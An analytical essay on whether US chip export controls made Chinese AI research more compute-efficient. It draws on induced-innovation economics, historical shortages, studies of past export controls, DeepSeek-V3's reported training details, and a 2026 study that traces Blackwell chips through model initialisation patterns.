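The market-size effect gives the laboratories with the most compute a strong reason to work on efficiency too, even if nobody restricts their supply. A method that saves 10% of operations frees 10,000 chips for a laboratory with 100,000, but only 1,000 for one with 10,000. The larger laboratory gains more unless each chip is worth at least ten times as much to the smaller one.

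The capability equation, y = a + b·log10(E·K) + c·log10(X), assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly one between compute and X. With b at 10 and c at 5, a laboratory that loses nine-tenths of its compute can always restore its score by increasing X a hundredfold, however little compute it has left. The cheapest way to reach any score is to spend two-thirds of the budget on compute, whatever chips cost. Scarcity therefore gives no reason to redirect research, so a rise in E can be entered into the equation, but the equation gives no way to predict one. If the true elasticity is below one, the equation also overstates how well extra staff and data can replace lost chips.

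Economists disagree about the elasticity of substitution between compute and human labour in AI research. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their model, compute and labour were substitutes, with an elasticity above one. In another, which allowed for the growing size of state-of-the-art models, they were complements, with an elasticity below one. The data are too limited to show which version is right.

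Hicks did not have to consider that the research itself might need the scarce input. Researchers usually have to test a new training method by training models with it, which takes chips. A shortage of chips therefore gives a laboratory more reason to look for savings but also slows the search. If researchers can learn enough from small experiments, the extra incentive may outweigh the delay. If a method's value shows only in large runs, a laboratory short of chips may fall behind in efficiency as well as in compute.

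### Switching methods and inventing new ones

When the price of compute rises, a laboratory may use less of it by switching to a method it already knows, without inventing anything. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a laboratory knows two ways to train a model. Method A takes 100 units of compute and 10 months of an engineer's time, while method B takes 50 units and 30 months. A month of engineering costs $4, and a unit of compute initially costs $1.

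| Method | Compute | Engineer-months | Cost with compute at $1 | Cost with compute at $2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, known | 100 | 10 | $140 | $240 |
| B, known | 50 | 30 | $170 | $220 |
| C, new | 50 | 12 | $98 | $148 |

When the price of compute doubles, the laboratory switches from A to B and halves its compute. It has substituted engineering for compute, so K falls and X rises. When the price drops again, it goes back to A. If the shortage instead prompts someone to invent method C, the laboratory will keep using it after the price drops, because C is cheaper than A at either price. Only the invention raises E, and other laboratories can use it too if they learn how it works.

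An outsider who sees only the compute count can't distinguish B from C, because both take 50 units. Knowing the number of engineers would help, as would seeing how the laboratory behaved once chips became cheap again. But the chip controls have never ended for long enough for anyone to observe that behaviour.

Some inventions also raise K without raising E. Chips with slow links, such as the H800, spend part of each run waiting for data. Software that shortens the wait lets them perform more operations per hour, but training the model still takes as many operations. A forecaster who estimates K from the number of chips and the length of the run, assuming the usual amount of waiting, will underestimate K and attribute to the algorithm a gain that came from better use of the hardware.

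### British cotton during the American Civil War

Hanlon studies a shortage that came from outside the industry and surprised most people. In 1860 Britain got 77% of its raw cotton from the American South and 17% from India. After the Civil War began in April 1861, the Union navy blockaded Southern ports. British output of cotton textiles fell by as much as half, and hundreds of thousands of mill workers lost their jobs or worked short hours.

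British mills turned to Indian cotton, which was hard to use. Its seeds were small and clung to the fibres, and American gins, the machines that remove seeds, tended to cut the fibres. Indian cotton also arrived with more dirt and leaf in it, partly because middlemen added dirt or salt water to increase the weight. The main obstacles were removing the seeds, opening the compressed fibres and cleaning them, all before spinning.

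Hanlon compared British patents from 1855 to 1876 for three kinds of machine that dealt with these obstacles and 19 other kinds used to prepare and spin cotton. Before the war, the three kinds made up about 4% to 6% of the patents in the comparison. Their share rose above 15% during the war, peaked in 1863, and fell back to 6% by 1867. Patents for the other 19 kinds didn't rise similarly, so a general boom in textile patents can't explain the pattern.

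Hanlon also found signs of real change outside the patent records, which might have reflected inventors' hopes more than working machines. Dobson & Barlow, a large maker of textile machinry, went through four gin designs in four years. It also received 53 orders to alter existing carding machines, which clean and separate fibres, and these orders covered at least 1,085 machines. Hanlon estimates that the waste from spinning Indian cotton fell by 19% to 30% between 1862 and 1868.

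Inventors worked on the cotton that had become relatively abundant. The simplest reading of Hicks would have predicted inventions that used less American cotton, which was the expensive input. If mills could readily replace one cotton with the other, Acemoglu's model predicts what the inventors did, and the available estimates suggest that mills could. An earlier study estimated the elasticity of substitution at 1.96. Hanlon's own estimates were above 5.5, though he had few years of data and considers them imprecise.

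Prices also fit this explanation. Indian cotton became much cheaper relative to American cotton early in the war, as expected when its relative supply rose. From late 1862 its relative price recovered, and it stayed at or above its pre-war level until 1874, even though Indian cotton was still relatively plentiful. The relative prices of Brazilian and Egyptian cotton, whose markets were too small to attract many inventors, remained low while those varieties were plentiful.

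Hicks is partly right about this case. Cotton of every kind was expensive during the war, so a machine that wasted less of it saved a scarce input. The choice between two kinds of cotton is also more like the choice between Nvidia's chips and Huawei's, so we can learn little from it about how easily researchers can replace computers. A Chinese laboratory that can't buy enough Nvidia chips might have its engineers work on software that makes Huawei chips easier to train with. That would be induced innovation, but it would raise the laboratory's K and might not raise E.

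Expectations also mattered to the inventors. In August 1862 *The Economist* predicted that after the war Southern cotton would be scarcer and costlier for some time, "and perhaps for ever". Many people in the trade doubted that the South could produce as much without slavery. An inventor who expected American cotton to return in a few months would have had little reason to design a new gin. The Lucas critique, read broadly, covers this effect of expectations too, but the result was a change in technology.

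### Energy prices and patents

Energy is much harder to replace than one variety of cotton, and Hicks's prediction fits energy better. In the best-known study, published in 2002, the economist David Popp examined American patents from 1970 to 1994 and found that inventors patented more energy-saving technology when energy prices were high. He also found that patenting depended on the stock of earlier inventions, whose usefulness he judged by how often later patents cited them. A price rise had more effect in fields where inventors had good earlier work to build on.

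Popp's second finding suggests a limit on how much a chip shortage can raise E. High prices give researchers a reason to look for savings, but what they find also depends on the ideas already available. A shortage that begins when many promising methods haven't been tried at scale should raise E more than the same shortage would ten years later, if most of those methods have been tried by then.

Matt Clancy, who writes about research on innovation, discusses the oil shocks of the 1970s among other crises in *When Extreme Necessity is the Mother of Invention*. He draws on work by the economists John Hassler, Per Krusell and Conny Olovsson, whose data suggest that the American economy turned away from oil. They estimate that firms could hardly replace energy with labour or capital in the short run (an elasticity of substitution far below one), and that energy-saving technology began to improve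 rapidly when the shocks came. Acemoglu's model predicts that, when the elasticity is this low, scarcity leads to research on saving the scarce input.

Oil shocks raised prices for almost everyone, though, so researchers have to compare different periods or technologies, rather than economies with and without a shock. Some of the energy-saving inventions of the late 1970s would presumably have appeared even if oil had stayed cheap, and Hicks would have called them autonomous.

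### The American controls of 2007

A study of an earlier American export control comes closer to providing that comparison. In June 2007 BIS restricted sales to China of certain products with both civilian and military uses. It controlled 59 categories of goods, having removed another 18 from its draft after companies objected. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, compared Chinese firms that had imported the controlled goods before 2007 with firms that had imported only goods from the 18 removed categories.

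The controls cut the value of controlled goods that exposed firms imported from the United States by 89.5% relative to the comparison group. The value imported from all countries fell by 55.4%, so other countries made up only part of the loss.

The exposed firms then did more research. Their R&D spending rose by 49.1% relative to the comparison group, their patent applications by 41.3%, and the number of inventors named on their patents by 30.4%. The increase began soon after the controls and lasted until at least 2013, when the data end. Private firms accounted for most of it.

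Not all of these patents were attempts to replace the missing goods. Applications related to the controlled technologies rose by 65.1%, but applications on other subjects also rose, by 41.6%. Hicks's argument is about the direction of research, but the firms seem to have increased research of all kinds. They may have redesigned products to work without the goods, or moved into other lines of business. Both would count as adaptation, but a patent on a new line of business does not save any of the scarce input.

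Domestic suppliers of the controlled goods behaved more as the theory predicts. Their patents on related technologies rose by 361%, while their other patents barely changed. The percentage is so large because the baseline was only about 0.02 patents per firm per year, and the increase was 0.07. Acemoglu's market-size effect explains the increase well, since the controls removed the suppliers' American competitors and left them with more customers. The equivalent for chips is a Chinese chipmaker that develops better products because Nvidia can't sell in China. This raises the supply of K there.

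The comparison group makes the study unusually convincing, but the size of the effect is less certain. When Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis after pairing each exposed firm with a similar unexposed one, the rise in patents was still statistically significant but the rise in R&D was not. Another method, which required complete records for every firm, found a significant rise in R&D but not in total patents. They put this down to the smaller sample. The estimates were still positive in both checks.

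BIS also chose the 18 exempt categories deliberately, based on how useful each product was to the military, how much of it American firms exported, and whether China could buy it elsewhere. In 2006, China's government began a fifteen-year programme to promote domestic innovation. If the programme favoured the militarily useful technologies that remained on the American list, some of the extra research would have happened without the controls. There is no sign that exposed firms were already pulling ahead before 2007, but a programme that started in 2006 would hardly have had time to show up in the data by then.

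Although the firms did more research, their sales fell by 3.4% and their capital by 5.7% in the short run, relative to the comparison group. Liu and colleagues do not settle whether the increase in research lasted or raised productivity. In the equation, R&D spending is part of X. Firms spend it to try to raise E, and patents are only partial evidence that they succeeded.

### Firms on the Entity List

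Studies of a different American control, the Entity List, have found the opposite. The list names foreign companies and institutions that American exporters need a licence to supply with certain goods and technologies, and BIS usually presumes that it will refuse the licence. The number of Chinese firms on the list grew from 3 in 1997 to 345 in 2022, and BIS added Huawei in May 2019.

In *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank working paper, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) compared firms that BIS listed between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted Chinese firms that had similar patent records. After listing, firms applied for 9.9% fewer patents, or 14.0% fewer when patents were weighted by how often later ones cited them. Unlisted firms in the same fields also patented slightly less.

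The evidence on the Entity List is divided, because other studies have found an increase. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, which covers companies on China's domestic stock markets from 2017 to 2022, reports more patents and more R&D among firms on the Entity List. Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025) report the same in *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, and also find increases among those firms' Chinese suppliers, although they call their paper "very preliminary".

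Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure research effort. Several studies use R&D intensity, which is R&D spending divided by a firm's assets or sales. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found that listed firms' total assets shrank while their R&D spending did not change significantly. If a firm keeps spending $10 million on R&D while its assets fall from $100 million to $80 million, its R&D intensity rises from 10% to 12.5%.

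A rise in research spending after a sanction is not by itself evidence that scarcity induced it. Huawei's R&D spending rose from 101.5 billion yuan in 2018 to 161.5 billion in 2022, according to figures in Hayakawa and Yang. But that growth, about 12% a year, was slower than the roughly 19% a year from 2015 to 2018. American restrictions hurt Huawei's sales, so it may well still have spent more on research than other firms would have done after such losses.

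Hayakawa and Yang also found that the firms facing the strictest licensing policy received more government subsidies. If such a firm does more research, it may be responding to the missing imports, the subsidy, or both. The firms with a better chance of a licence built up their inventories, which looks more like preparation for tighter rules than innovation.

### Lost goods, lost collaborators and lost customers

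The results from 2007 and from Cao and colleagues may differ because the two groups of firms lost different things. The 2007 controls cut off goods, while being put on the Entity List also made it harder for a Chinese firm to work with Americans. Between 2002 and 2012, US inventors contributed to about a third of the patents that Chinese applicants obtained through the American, European and international systems.

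Cao and colleagues found that the fall in patenting came entirely from firms that had worked with American inventors before their BIS listing. Firms without such partners patented no less, and by some measures more. Engineers who lose access to a component can try to invent a substitute, but Chinese inventors who lost American partners also lost some of the knowledge they would have used to do that. In Popp's terms, this weakened the stock of knowledge they could build on.

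Losing customers also discourages research. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Market Contraction and Innovation Divergence*, found that Chinese firms more exposed to American import tariffs applied for fewer patents. A tariff on a firm's exports shrinks the market for anything it invents without reducing its supply of inputs. Some companies on the Entity List lost sales as well as inputs. Huawei, for example, lost access to Google's services for its phones, so a fall in its patents would not have shown how it responded to a shortage of inputs alone.

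A shortage probably induces more invention among firms that already know how to do research, which would favor an established AI laboratory with experienced staff over a new one. In the World Bank study, patenting fell less among firms that already had many patents, and in industries where China was closer to American technology. The 2007 study found that firms with earlier patents increased their patenting more than firms without any.

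The studies of the two controls have mostly similar findings on domestic suppliers. Cao and colleagues found that patents rose modestly in the fields that supply technology to the sanctioned fields, even though patents fell elsewhere. This resembles the surge among suppliers after 2007 and the increase Liu, Ruan and Zheng found among the suppliers of listed firms. In each case, an American supplier had left a gap in the Chinese market.

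Some of the remaining difference may come from which patents each study counted. The 2007 study included utility models, a Chinese category for smaller technical improvements that have to meet a lower standard. Cao and colleagues counted only invention patents. If firms responded to missing imports with many small adaptations, more of these would appear in the 2007 study. In both studies, many firms had no patents in a given year, which makes percentage changes sensitive to the statistical method. The 2007 study also followed firms for six years after the controls, while many firms in the World Bank study joined the list only in 2018 or 2019. Research that took several years to produce a patent would be missing from the later study.

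Chip controls resemble the 2007 controls more than the Entity List in that they take away hardware but leave Chinese researchers free to read American papers and use openly published code. The 2007 study is therefore the better guide to whether laboratories will try harder to save compute, but it covered mostly manufacturers and measured patents, so it is a poor guide to how much they will succeed. AI researchers usually publish training methods in papers or keep them secret, so a method can halve the compute needed for a model without being patented.

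## Did chip scarcity make Chinese AI research more efficient?

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a model that came close to the best American ones on many tests and was trained with about a tenth of the compute of Meta's largest model. Some commentators credited US chip export controls for this efficiency. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that "Scarcity fosters innovation", and that engineers who could not buy unlimited chips had learned to make better use of the ones they had. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* later made the same claim about Chinese AI companies in general.

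V3 was certainly efficient, but showing that chip scarcity was the cause requires a comparison with what DeepSeek would have achieved with all the chips it wanted. There is good evidence that restricted chips influenced DeepSeek's engineering, though much weaker evidence that they raised algorithmic efficiency beyond the existing trend.

### What DeepSeek reported

According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. The main run covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.664 million chip-hours, a little under two months. Training the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 chip-hours, and post-training took 5,000. The total was 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

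These figures are consistent with one another. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the main run needed about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Each chip would have performed about 340 trillion operations per second, or 35% of its rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which is normal for a large run. However, most of the training arithmetic used an 8-bit format, in which the chip is twice as fast, so a run twice as large would also have been possible in the same time. Outsiders can check the size of a published model, but they have to trust the reported number of tokens.

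Meta used 30.84 million H100 hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, about 11 times as many chip-hours, according to Sanderson, Foley and colleagues' *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). They warn that the two companies used different chips and the models differ in many other ways.

### Working around slow links

V3 has 671 billion parameters, most of them in small sub-networks called experts. For each token, the model uses only eight of the 256 experts in a layer. This design, called mixture of experts, reduces arithmetic but adds communication, because the experts are spread over many servers and each token's data has to reach the right ones. DeepSeek found that communication between servers took about as long as the arithmetic, so chips that did one and then the other would have spent about half their time waiting.

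DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method called DualPipe to avoid this. It divides the work into chunks, and the chips do the arithmetic for one chunk while the data for another is in transit. DeepSeek also limited each token to experts on at most four servers. A token's data crosses the network once for each server and then reaches the right chips over the faster links inside it, so a token whose experts would have been on eight servers causes half as much network traffic. During training, these methods used up to 20 of each H800's 132 processor cores for communication.

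In a later paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), the company's engineers say they avoided tensor parallelism because the H800's reduced links made it inefficient. Tensor parallelism splits a single layer of the model across several chips. Avoiding it is the clearest case of a design decision that followed from the export rules.

It is less clear whether the slower links prompted DualPipe and the four-server limit. Both mainly deal with traffic between servers, whereas Nvidia had slowed the links inside each server. DeepSeek's servers had eight network cards, each able to send about 50 gigabytes per second, the same as Nvidia's own H100 servers, so a laboratory training V3 on H100s would have had much the same problem. The four-server limit would have suited that laboratory even better, because the H100's internal links are more than twice as fast as the H800's.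 The slower links may still have contributed indirectly, because a laboratory with faster ones could have used tensor parallelism and spread the model over fewer servers.

In any case, hiding communication raises K and leaves E unchanged.

### Savings that work on any chip

V3's biggest saving in operations came from the mixture-of-experts design. Training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token. This is a gain in E if the two models are about equally capable.

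But mixture-of-experts models are older than the chip controls. Google, which was not short of chips, had already published one such model, the Switch Transformer. It trained about seven times as fast as a comparable conventional model. DeepSeek improved the design by using more and smaller experts and finding a better way to spread work evenly among them. An early DeepSeek model with this design matched Meta's Llama 2 7B with 40% of the compute. DeepSeek made these refinements after October 2022, so scarcity could have encouraged them, but it can't explain the original invention.

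DeepSeek's second saving came from doing most of V3's training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed compared with 16-bit numbers. Nvidia already supplied software for this, but the H800 rounds too heavily when it adds up many 8-bit products, and in one of DeepSeek's tests the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek solved this by moving the running total to more precise storage after every 128 products. In trial runs, the 8-bit models had a loss within 0.25% of their 16-bit counterparts. The H100 rounds in the same way, so American laboratories had the same problem and could use the same solution. Like DualPipe, low-precision training mostly increases the number of operations per hour.

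The third saving is in attention, the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones. A model in use has to keep a record of those earlier tokens in memory. DeepSeek compressed this record to about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. For a text of 128,000 tokens, the longest V3 accepts, the record takes up 9 gigabytes instead of 66. This is very useful for serving customers and for reinforcement learning, but it does little to reduce the number of operations in the main training run.

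Of the three, only mixture of experts greatly reduced the number of operations needed to train V3, and it also has the longest history outside China.

### How short of chips DeepSeek was

Zhao and colleagues give direct evidence that regulation limited DeepSeek's compute. The network they designed for V3 could have connected 16,384 chips, but "policy and regulatory constraints" kept it to just over 2,000. DeepSeek's chief executive told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and that money had never been an obstacle.

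Others think the shortage was mild. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) points out that the first American rules still allowed exports of chips that performed as well as American ones. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, cited reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek owned about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including H800s and H20s. He guessed that this was within a factor of two or three of what the major American laboratories had.

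Both accounts could be true. A company with 50,000 chips may use most of them for experiments and for serving customers, and the 2,048 used for the V3 run would be only 4% of the total. But if Amodei's figure is right, DeepSeek's researchers had far more compute than the V3 run suggests, which weakens the case that scarcity caused their success.

### Fifteen months of ordinary progress

Separating induced savings from ordinary progress takes an estimate of the usual rate. A common one is that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, the time it takes to make up a gap in compute is

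years = log(gap) / log(yearly gain) = log(4) / log(3) = 1.26 for a fourfold gap

or about 15 months. Suppose an American laboratory releases a model and a Chinese laboratory matches it 15 months later with a quarter of the compute. Efficiency has risen fourfold, but all of that is ordinary progress, and the chip controls need not have contributed anything.

If the Chinese laboratory manages it in ten months, ordinary progress accounts for a factor of 2.5 and leaves a factor of 1.6 unexplained, equivalent to 2 points when b is 10. If the trend estimate is right, the induced gain is at most 1.6, because better staff, undercounted compute or luck could account for some of it.

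### Amodei's argument from the trend

In January 2025, Amodei applied similar reasoning to V3 in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, arguing that it was "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". He had an interest in the answer, since his company, Anthropic, competes with DeepSeek and he called for stricter export controls in the same essay.

He compared V3 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he said had cost "a few $10M's" to train. He guessed that training costs at a given level of performance were falling about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Sonnet should have cost three or four times less by the time V3 was trained. He also judged V3 worse than Sonnet, by the equivalent of about a factor of two in compute. On the existing trend, V3 should have cost about eight times less than Sonnet, and he called DeepSeek's figure of $6 million "on-trend at best". He concluded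 that the export controls were not the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations.

An expected ratio of eight is too high by Amodei's own dates. He said V3 matched American models that were seven to ten months older. If costs fall fourfold a year, they fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 in that time. Multiplying by the factor of two for quality gives an expected ratio of 4.5 to 6.3. The table repeats the calculation with two slower trends from the research literature.

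| Assumed yearly gain | Expected cost of Sonnet relative to V3 | Time to make up a fourfold compute gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 4.5 to 6.3 times | 12 months |
| 3-fold | 3.8 to 5.0 times | 15 months |
| 2.1-fold | 3.1 to 3.7 times | 22 months |

If Sonnet cost $30 million, the actual ratio was 5.4. V3 was then on trend if the trend is fourfold a year, slightly ahead if it is threefold, and ahead by a factor of about 1.5 if it is 2.1-fold. But "a few" tens of millions could mean $20 million, for a ratio of 3.6, or $40 million, for a ratio of 7.2. Depending on the assumptions, the unexplained gain could range from none to a little more than a factor of two. Costs also depend on chip rental prices, so even an exact cost ratio would only approximate the change in E.

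V3 looks much more impressive next to Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released five months earlier. Llama took 11.5 times as much compute to train. At a rate of threefold a year, five months of efficiency progress accounts for a factor of 1.6, leaving a factor of 7.3 unexplained.

That is close to the sevenfold gain Sanderson and colleagues attribute to mixture of experts, which Meta chose not to use for Llama 3.1. If their estimate applies, DeepSeek's lead over Meta came mostly from adopting a known design. Other estimates of the gain from mixture of experts are as low as twofold, which would leave a factor of more than three unexplained. The size of DeepSeek's lead depends more on which model it is compared with than on anything specific to DeepSeek.

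Even with better cost figures, Amodei's argument would not rule out that scarcity helped DeepSeek. He shows that V3 was roughly where leading American laboratories would have been, but DeepSeek was a small newcomer and might have fallen behind them without the pressure of scarcity. But American laboratories were achieving similar savings with plenty of chips, so a shortage isn't necessary to produce them. Amodei also notes that companies usually spend such savings on training larger models, which gives even a company with plenty of chips a reason to look for them.

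### Research also uses chips

A chip shortage also limits the experiments that researchers can run to find better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that AI laboratories often use much of their compute for experiments. Whitfill and Wu's estimates in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) leave open whether extra researchers could make up for the missing experiments.

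Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute such research had taken. He listed 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3. For each one, he added up the operations in the original paper's experiments and recorded the combined speed of the chips they ran on, where the paper gave enough information.

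Many of the innovations needed little compute to develop. The experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on eight chips. A quarter of the innovations took almost no compute, because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics and could be tested without a full training run. About half would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to eight H100s, or to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

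He acknowledges that his method misses much of the compute. It omits failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, and it covers only open models. It also counts every innovation equally, although a few account for most of the progress.

DeepSeek's 8-bit training shows how much compute the later tests can take. Before using the method for V3, DeepSeek tested it by training a model about the size of V3's predecessor, V2, on roughly a trillion tokens. V2 uses 21 billion parameters per token, so each test run took about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. With a 16-bit run for comparison, the total was about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, some 6,000 times as much as the experiments in the transformer paper. DeepSeek had enough compute to do this, since the total was still only 8% of what V3's main run used.

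Such research also needs more and more compute. Barnett found that compute use grew 2.5-fold a year among innovations that needed more than a negligible amount. If that trend continues, the median such innovation will take 10^24 FLOP by 2028. A cluster like the one DeepSeek used for V3 would need about two and a half weeks for each, not counting failures. The chip shortage may therefore have done little harm to Chinese research in 2024 but could do more later.

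Barnett also did not model how researchers would adapt to a shortage. He expects them to run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner, and perhaps turn to methods that take less compute to develop. This is Hicks's argument about scarce inputs applied to research.

### Methods that pay off only at large scale

A method may save a different share of compute in a large run than in a small experiment. Sanderson and colleagues divide innovations into those that help at every scale and those that help mainly at large scale. They tested both kinds on small language models of two sizes. Innovations of the first kind, used together, were equivalent to having up to 3.5 times as much compute. The second kind made the smaller models worse, but this disadvantage disappeared as the models grew. They conclude that hardware limits would slow progress without stopping it.

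In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues argue that scale matters much more. They compared transformers with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets gives a gap of several hundredfold. Most other innovations they tested gave small savings that did not change with scale. The benefits of two changes, the switch to transformers and a better way of dividing compute between model size and data, do grow with scale. They estimate that these two account for 88% of the progress they could explain from 2012 to 2023, measured in logarithms.

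If they are right, a laboratory cut off from large amounts of compute gains less from any new method of this kind. It may also overlook the method, because the benefit is hard to see in small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues warn that restrictions on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially, which is nearly the opposite of Barnett's conclusion.

The two findings are easier to reconcile for DeepSeek than for a small university group. DeepSeek had a fraction of the compute of the largest American laboratories, but V3's main training run still used far more compute than any experiment on Barnett's list would require. Sanderson and colleagues suggest that mixture of experts helps most above 10^23 FLOP, and V3 used 33 times that. The two changes that matter most in Gundlach and colleagues' analysis were public knowledge by 2022, so DeepSeek could use them without having discovered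 them.

The extrapolation is also uncertain because the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and V3 uses more than a thousand times as many for each token.

Their work also complicates the 15-month calculation. They put progress at about 2.1-fold a year, against 2.8-fold in the earlier study behind the usual threefold figure, and they show that any such rate depends on the model chosen as a baseline. A series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models appears to gain 63% a year in efficiency when compared with an LSTM, but has a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary transformer. A slower trend leaves more of V3's efficiency unexplained, which strengthens the case that scarcity made research more efficient. But the trend is slower because gains depend on large amounts of compute, and that makes it less likely that a shortage of chips would speed up research.

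### Traces of Blackwell chips in newer models

All these comparisons assume that outsiders know roughly how much compute Chinese laboratories have. In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, gave reason to doubt this for the newest models. Six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group had patterns in their published parameters that match Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. Earlier models from the same companies matched the H100's generation, Hopper.

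The inference depends on how training begins. A developer first fills the model with random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. The chip divides this work among its processor cores, so the number of cores affects which random number goes to which position in the model. Hopper chips in this class have 132 cores, B200 and B300 Blackwell chips have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152. The same seed therefore produces a different arrangement for each core count.

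Training changes nearly all of these numbers, but a few stay the same. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), a Russian report on the study, gives the example of parameters for words or symbols that never appeared in the training data. The researchers searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and core layout for ones that would reproduce the unchanged numbers.

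With so many combinations, some will match by accident. Unemployment Labs calculates that the best accidental match should be about 8 standard deviations above the average, but the strongest matches for the six models were between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it. The match disappeared when the researchers changed the assumed number of cores, according to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*.

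They also tested the method on real chips. A B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of numbers in DeepSeek-V4-Flash bit for bit. Another 16 rows matched closely, and training had partly altered the other 8. An H100 reproduced none of them. For V3, the H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving numbers, while the B300 failed. A GB200 also reproduced the 13 surviving rows in Moonshot's Kimi K3. The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

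This is strong evidence of which chips generated the starting numbers, but weaker evidence of which chips were used for training, since a developer could start a model on one kind of chip and train it on another. One of Moonshot's models, Kimi K2.7-Code, combines older parameters that match Hopper with a small part that matches Blackwell. The report therefore presents its findings only as support for the inference that Blackwell chips were also used for training, and it doesn't establish where the chips were.

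AMD's MI300X in an unusual configuration could produce the same pattern. The researchers ruled this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and consider it very unlikely for the other models. Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as Kimi K3 and may be a further-trained version of it, so the six models are not six independent cases.

Outside checks are still limited. DePue says that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic verified the results, but he doesn't name them. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese news report, cites a 14 November analysis that found the published code came with data for only five sets of parameters. No outside group had yet repeated all the tests on physical chips.

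### How hidden compute passes for efficiency

Suppose a forecaster believes that a laboratory trained its model on 2,000 H800s for two months, but it used 2,000 B200s. A B200 performs about 2.3 times as many 16-bit operations per second, so the true K is about 2.3 times the estimate. The model scores higher than the forecaster expected, by 3.6 points if b is 10. The forecaster attributes the difference to better methods and credits the laboratory with 2.3 times the efficiency, or about nine months of ordinary progress. If the true K were four times the estimate, the error would look like 15 months of progress.

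For open models, a forecaster can avoid this error by calculating K from the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens, as in the check on V3, because that calculation doesn't depend on the type of chip. It does depend on the accuracy of the developer's token figure, and it leaves out compute spent on experiments, discarded versions of the model and generating training data. A laboratory with more chips than outsiders realize can run more experiments and find better methods. Its gain in E would be real, but it would come from having more compute, whereas the scarcity argument attributes such gains to having less.

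The study's estimates of chip numbers can't be used to check how much compute there was, because they were derived from an estimate of that compute. Unemployment Labs calculated compute from model size and training data, then divided by the assumed speed of the chips and length of the run. This gave 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, within a possible range of 750 to 6,000. Unemployment Labs says it is not confident in these numbers, according to The Vanguard.

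For V3, the study mostly supports DeepSeek's account. The model is consistent with training on Hopper chips, although the method can't distinguish an H800 from an H100. The same calculation gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. The findings matter more for 2026 models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3. If their developers had Blackwell chips, high scores from these models are poor evidence of what laboratories can achieve without advanced chips.

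Some Chinese laboratories appear not to have switched. The newest models that Unemployment Labs could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun still matched Hopper.

### Learning from rivals' answers

A laboratory can also save compute by training its model on the answers of a competitor's model, which is called distillation. The compute used to train the competitor's model isn't counted in the new model's K, so the laboratory's methods seem more efficient than they are.

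Reports in January 2025 alleged that DeepSeek had learned from Western models in this way. Amodei took no position on them and accepted DeepSeek's description of its training for the sake of argument. If the reports were true, the effect on V3 would be hard to measure. Post-training, when developers usually add example answers, took only 0.2% of V3's chip-hours, and DeepSeek reports that V3 was already the strongest open model before that stage. Rivals' answers could explain that early lead only if they were also among the 14.8 trillion tokens of the main training run, for instance on web pages written with the help of chatbots.

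The effect would not have to be large to matter. In the earlier example, a laboratory made up a fourfold gap in ten months, and ordinary progress explained all but a factor of 1.6. If using rivals' answers helped as much as having 1.6 times the compute, it would account for that remaining factor without any contribution from scarcity.

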